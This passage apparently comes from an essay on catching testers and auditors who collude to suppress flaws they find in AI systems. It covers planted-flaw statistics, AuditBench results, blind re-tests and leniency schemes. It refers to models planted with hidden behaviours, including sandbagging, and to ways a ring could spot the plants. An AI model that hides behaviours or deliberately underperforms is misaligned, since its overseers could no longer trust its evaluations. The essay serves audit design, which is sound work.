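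| AuditBench behaviours, hardest models | AI agent with various tools | Found in 22% of attempts |
| Sandbagging in two of five models | One human team | One model classified correctly, later two |

Newer agents would probably do better, but these searchers missed many planted flaws even though none of them had a reason to hide anything. An organiser who treated every missed flaw as suppression would have accused honest searchers.

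### How many plants does an organiser need?

Suppose an honest tester finds 70% of planted flaws. A dishonest one finds as many but suppresses a fifth of them, and so reports 56%. With 10 planted flaws, the honest tester reports 7 on average and the dishonest one 5.6. The standard deviation of the honest result is about 1.4, so the gap is about one standard deviation. With 100 planted flaws, the averages are 70 and 56 and the standard deviation is about 4.6, so the gap is about three standard deviations.

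The table shows what happens if the organiser investigates everyone whose score is at or below a cut-off:

| Plants | Gap in standard deviations | Cut-off | Honest testers investigated | Dishonest testers investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 4 | 5% | 24% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 16 | 4% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 62 | 5% | 90% |

Planted flaws that are hard to find are much less useful. If honest testers find only 22% of them, as the agents did on AuditBench's hardest models, 100 planted flaws again give a gap of about one standard deviation. The organiser would need roughly 800 to raise the gap to three.

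These figures also assume that the organiser knows how often an honest tester would succeed, which depends heavily on the planted flaw. The AuditBench agent, using only ordinary chat, identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in 17 of 64. The organiser should therefore compare testers who faced the same planted flaws.

Testers also differ in skill, so a score of 56% may just reflect lower ability. The organiser can allow for this by comparing each tester's results on serious and trivial plants. A tester who still suppresses a fifth of all finds, but only serious ones, would report 70% of the trivial plants and 42% of the serious ones. With 50 of each, that gap is also about three standard deviations, and it doesn't depend on the tester's general skill. The two kinds must be equally hard to find, which the organiser can check against other testers' results.

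Access logs are even better evidence. If they show that a tester triggered 70 planted flaws but reported only 56, the organiser can ask about the 14 specific flaws left out. Some omissions may be honest mistakes. For example, AuditBench agents sometimes read summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation and mistook this for flattery.

### Cost, leaks and recognisable plants

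AuditBench put one behaviour in each model. Planting a hundred in a single model might make them interfere with one another and make the model unlike the real product. An organiser could instead plant ten in each of ten contests, but a ring could then suppress real flaws for months before there were enough results to detect it. Flaws are easier to plant in the software around a model, since an engineer can quickly remove a permission check from a test copy.

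The organiser can't safely plant flaws in a live product because attackers could find them too. The method therefore suits audits and private campaigns better than public bounties. A bounty would also have to pay for reports of planted flaws, or honest testers would go unpaid for finding them. A tester who reported 70 planted flaws at $500 each would earn $35,000.

A ring that obtains the list of planted flaws can report all of them and suppress only real flaws, which would make its members look more honest than anyone else. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) describes a similar attack on crowdsourced work, in which colluding workers can identify the small set of questions with known answers that organisers mix in. Few staff should know the list, and the organiser should replace the planted flaws after each contest.

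Giving each tester different plants makes collusion easier. If each copy of the system contains a random half of the plants, ring members can compare copies and conclude that any flaw missing from one of them is a plant. Two members would identify half of the plants in each copy this way, and four would identify seven-eighths. It is safer to plant the same flaws in every copy and vary only harmless details, such as the invented customers suggested earlier.

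Some planted flaws also leave traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow topic. The difference revealed the topic even when the models were processing unrelated text. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general aim as agents that could only chat with the models.

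Comparing the two versions requires access to their internals, which an auditor might have but a bounty hunter usually won't. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces of planting, though in some cases it weakened the planted behaviour. Anthropic also cautions that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models. A tester who reports every planted flaw could still be hiding real ones.

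### Blind re-tests

A *blind re-test* uses real flaws, so there is no list of planted flaws to leak. The organiser hires a second team to test part of the same system and tells neither team about the other. The back-checks in Gujarat were a simple version of this. The organiser should keep an unchanged copy of the system and choose what to re-test only after the first report arrives.

Suppose an auditor examines ten areas and suppresses one flaw in each of five. A second team re-tests two areas at random and finds 70% of the flaws there. The team has a 59% chance of finding at least one suppressed flaw. If the auditor suppressed only one flaw, the chance is 14%.

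If a second team finds a flaw missing from an auditor's report, that doesn't prove the auditor suppressed it, because honest auditors miss flaws too. It is more suspicious if the same auditor repeatedly omits severe flaws that second teams find within hours.

The re-test fails if members of the same ring do both audits. The second team leaves out the same flaws as the first, and the buyer gets two clean reports instead of one. If 5 of 20 eligible auditors belong to a ring and one of them does the first audit, a randomly chosen second auditor has a 21% chance of belonging to it too. If two of only three eligible auditors belong to the ring and one of them does the first audit, the chance is 50%.

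Planted flaws could expose this pair. Two honest testers who each independently find 70% of 100 planted flaws would both miss about 9. If they found flaws at the same rate but agreed to leave the same 20 out of their reports, about 27 would be missing from both. That gap is more than six standard deviations, twice what one dishonest tester suppressing 20 flaws would produce. Flaws that are very hard to find could produce the same pattern, so the organiser should check whether other testers found the missing ones.

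An organiser could also run its own AI agents as the second team. A newly started agent has no friendships with the auditors and no favours to return, although it may miss the same flaws as testers who use the same model.

### Letting the first to confess go free

Friends who share only their common findings leave few statistical traces, but each of them knows about the ring. Under a *leniency* policy, the first member to confess escapes punishment.

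Suppose two testers each expect to earn another $4,000 from their ring, and exposure would cost each of them $10,000. Without leniency, confessing costs $10,000, so both stay silent. With leniency, the first to confess gives up only the future $4,000. A tester who stays silent keeps that income if the partner also stays silent, but loses $10,000 if the partner confesses. Confessing first is therefore better for a tester who thinks the partner is more than 29% likely to confess. The partner can make the same calculation, so suspicion alone may lead both to try to confess first.

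With a penalty of only $1,000, the figure rises from 29% to 80%. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment on leniency whose results fit this reasoning. The size of the fine was the main deterrent, even when nobody outside the cartel could detect the collusion. Participants seemed to be deterred mainly by the fear that a partner would report them.

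Real cartels are harder to study because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses a model to predict how leniency for members who confess should change the number of cartels discovered. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump at first, and if it also deters cartels, they should later fall below their old level. American cases over 20 years were consistent with both effects.

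The European evidence is weaker. *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?* (Gärtner and Zhou, 2012) examined 16 years of European Commission decisions and found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. Those confessions may have helped the authorities punish the cartels, but they came too late to break them up.

Leniency could even strengthen a ring, because members can threaten to report a partner who breaks their agreement without being penalized themselves. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues tested this in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008) with pairs of participants who set prices repeatedly and could form a cartel by discussing them. Each cartel had a 10% chance of being detected in every round, except in the group without penalties.

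| Rule | Chance per round that a pair without a cartel formed one | Chance per round that a member reported a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 71.6% | Not possible |
| Fines only | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Fines, with leniency for a lone informer | 17.8% | 50.7% |
| The same, plus the partner's fine as a reward | 22.0% | 93.7% |

Reporting a cartel to punish a partner mattered most when there were fines but no leniency. In that case, 29% of participants whose partner had undercut them reported the cartel, although they had to pay the full fine themselves. Under leniency, participants who undercut their partner usually reported the cartel secretly at the same time, so the partner could no longer threaten to report it.

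However, the cartels that formed under leniency were more stable, and average prices were no lower than without penalties. Prices fell to the competitive level only when informers received a reward. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which leniency has no effect on sufficiently patient firms and may even increase collusion.

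### Penalties without a court

A bounty organiser can't jail anyone and may struggle to recover money it has already paid, so its most reliable penalty is to keep unpaid awards. If it holds back 20% of every award for six months, a tester who earns $2,000 a month stands to lose about $2,400 once six months of awards have built up. In the two-member example, that penalty makes confessing worthwhile only if the partner is at least 63% likely to confess. Holding back more would strengthen the threat, but honest testers would have to wait for more of their money.

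A ban does little harm to a tester who can return under a new name. It does more harm if the old account had a reputation that brought invitations to private campaigns. Identity checks before payment make it harder to return, though a banned tester could ask a friend to collect the money. Audit firms have more to lose, because they can't easily change their names and their clients would hear about a ban.

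Rewards can make up for weak penalties. In January 2026 the US government paid its first antitrust informer reward, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in an online used-car auction (Morgan Lewis, *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program*, 2026). The reward was about 30% of the $3.28 million fine the company paid. An official described a "frenzy" of new reports since the scheme began, but that doesn't show how many were accurate.

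A bounty program could reward informers with money forfeited by the other colluders. Suppose four ring members each have $5,000 in unpaid awards. The first to confess keeps their own $5,000 and receives 30% of the $15,000 the other three forfeit, or $4,500. If each member expected to make another $4,000 by staying in the ring, confessing would earn them more, even if they were certain the others would never talk. But leniency and rewards don't work against one person with ten accounts, because there is no accomplice to confess.

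When an auditor suppresses findings, the informer might be a junior employee who saw the original findings. The reward should come from a regulator or another independent body, because the developer may have paid for the auditor's silence. The auditor's confidentiality contract would also need an exception for such reports.

### False accusations

Rewarding informers also gives people a reason to make false accusations. When participants are paid from a shared pot, an accuser can gain even without a reward, because a rival's forfeited points make everyone else's points worth more.

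Some participants in the 2008 experiment formed cartels mainly to report their partners and collect the reward. A tester could do the same by persuading a newcomer to share a finding and then reporting the newcomer. To prevent this, the organiser could refuse to reward whoever proposed the scheme. Bigoni and colleagues tried excluding ringleaders from leniency and found that this did not weaken deterrence, though prices rose. They regard this result as very preliminary.

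Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to reward the first cartel member or manager who provides "hard information" about an undetected cartel. Screenshots of messages are poor evidence because anyone can fake them. A correct prediction is more convincing. For example, an informer could tell the organiser in advance which accounts will report which flaw by Friday.

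Someone who secretly controls several accounts could report them for collusion to collect the informer's reward. This loses money if the reward is always smaller than what the accused accounts forfeit, as with a $4,500 reward for exposing accounts that lose $15,000. A fixed reward of $10,000 for exposing three accounts with no money in them would be easy to exploit, because the accounts would have nothing to forfeit.

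The organiser should withhold disputed awards until the accused testers have seen the evidence and replied. It can hide the informer's name from them but should know who the informer is, because an anonymous accuser with a disposable account risks nothing by lying. It can still check the logs or order a re-test in response to an anonymous tip.
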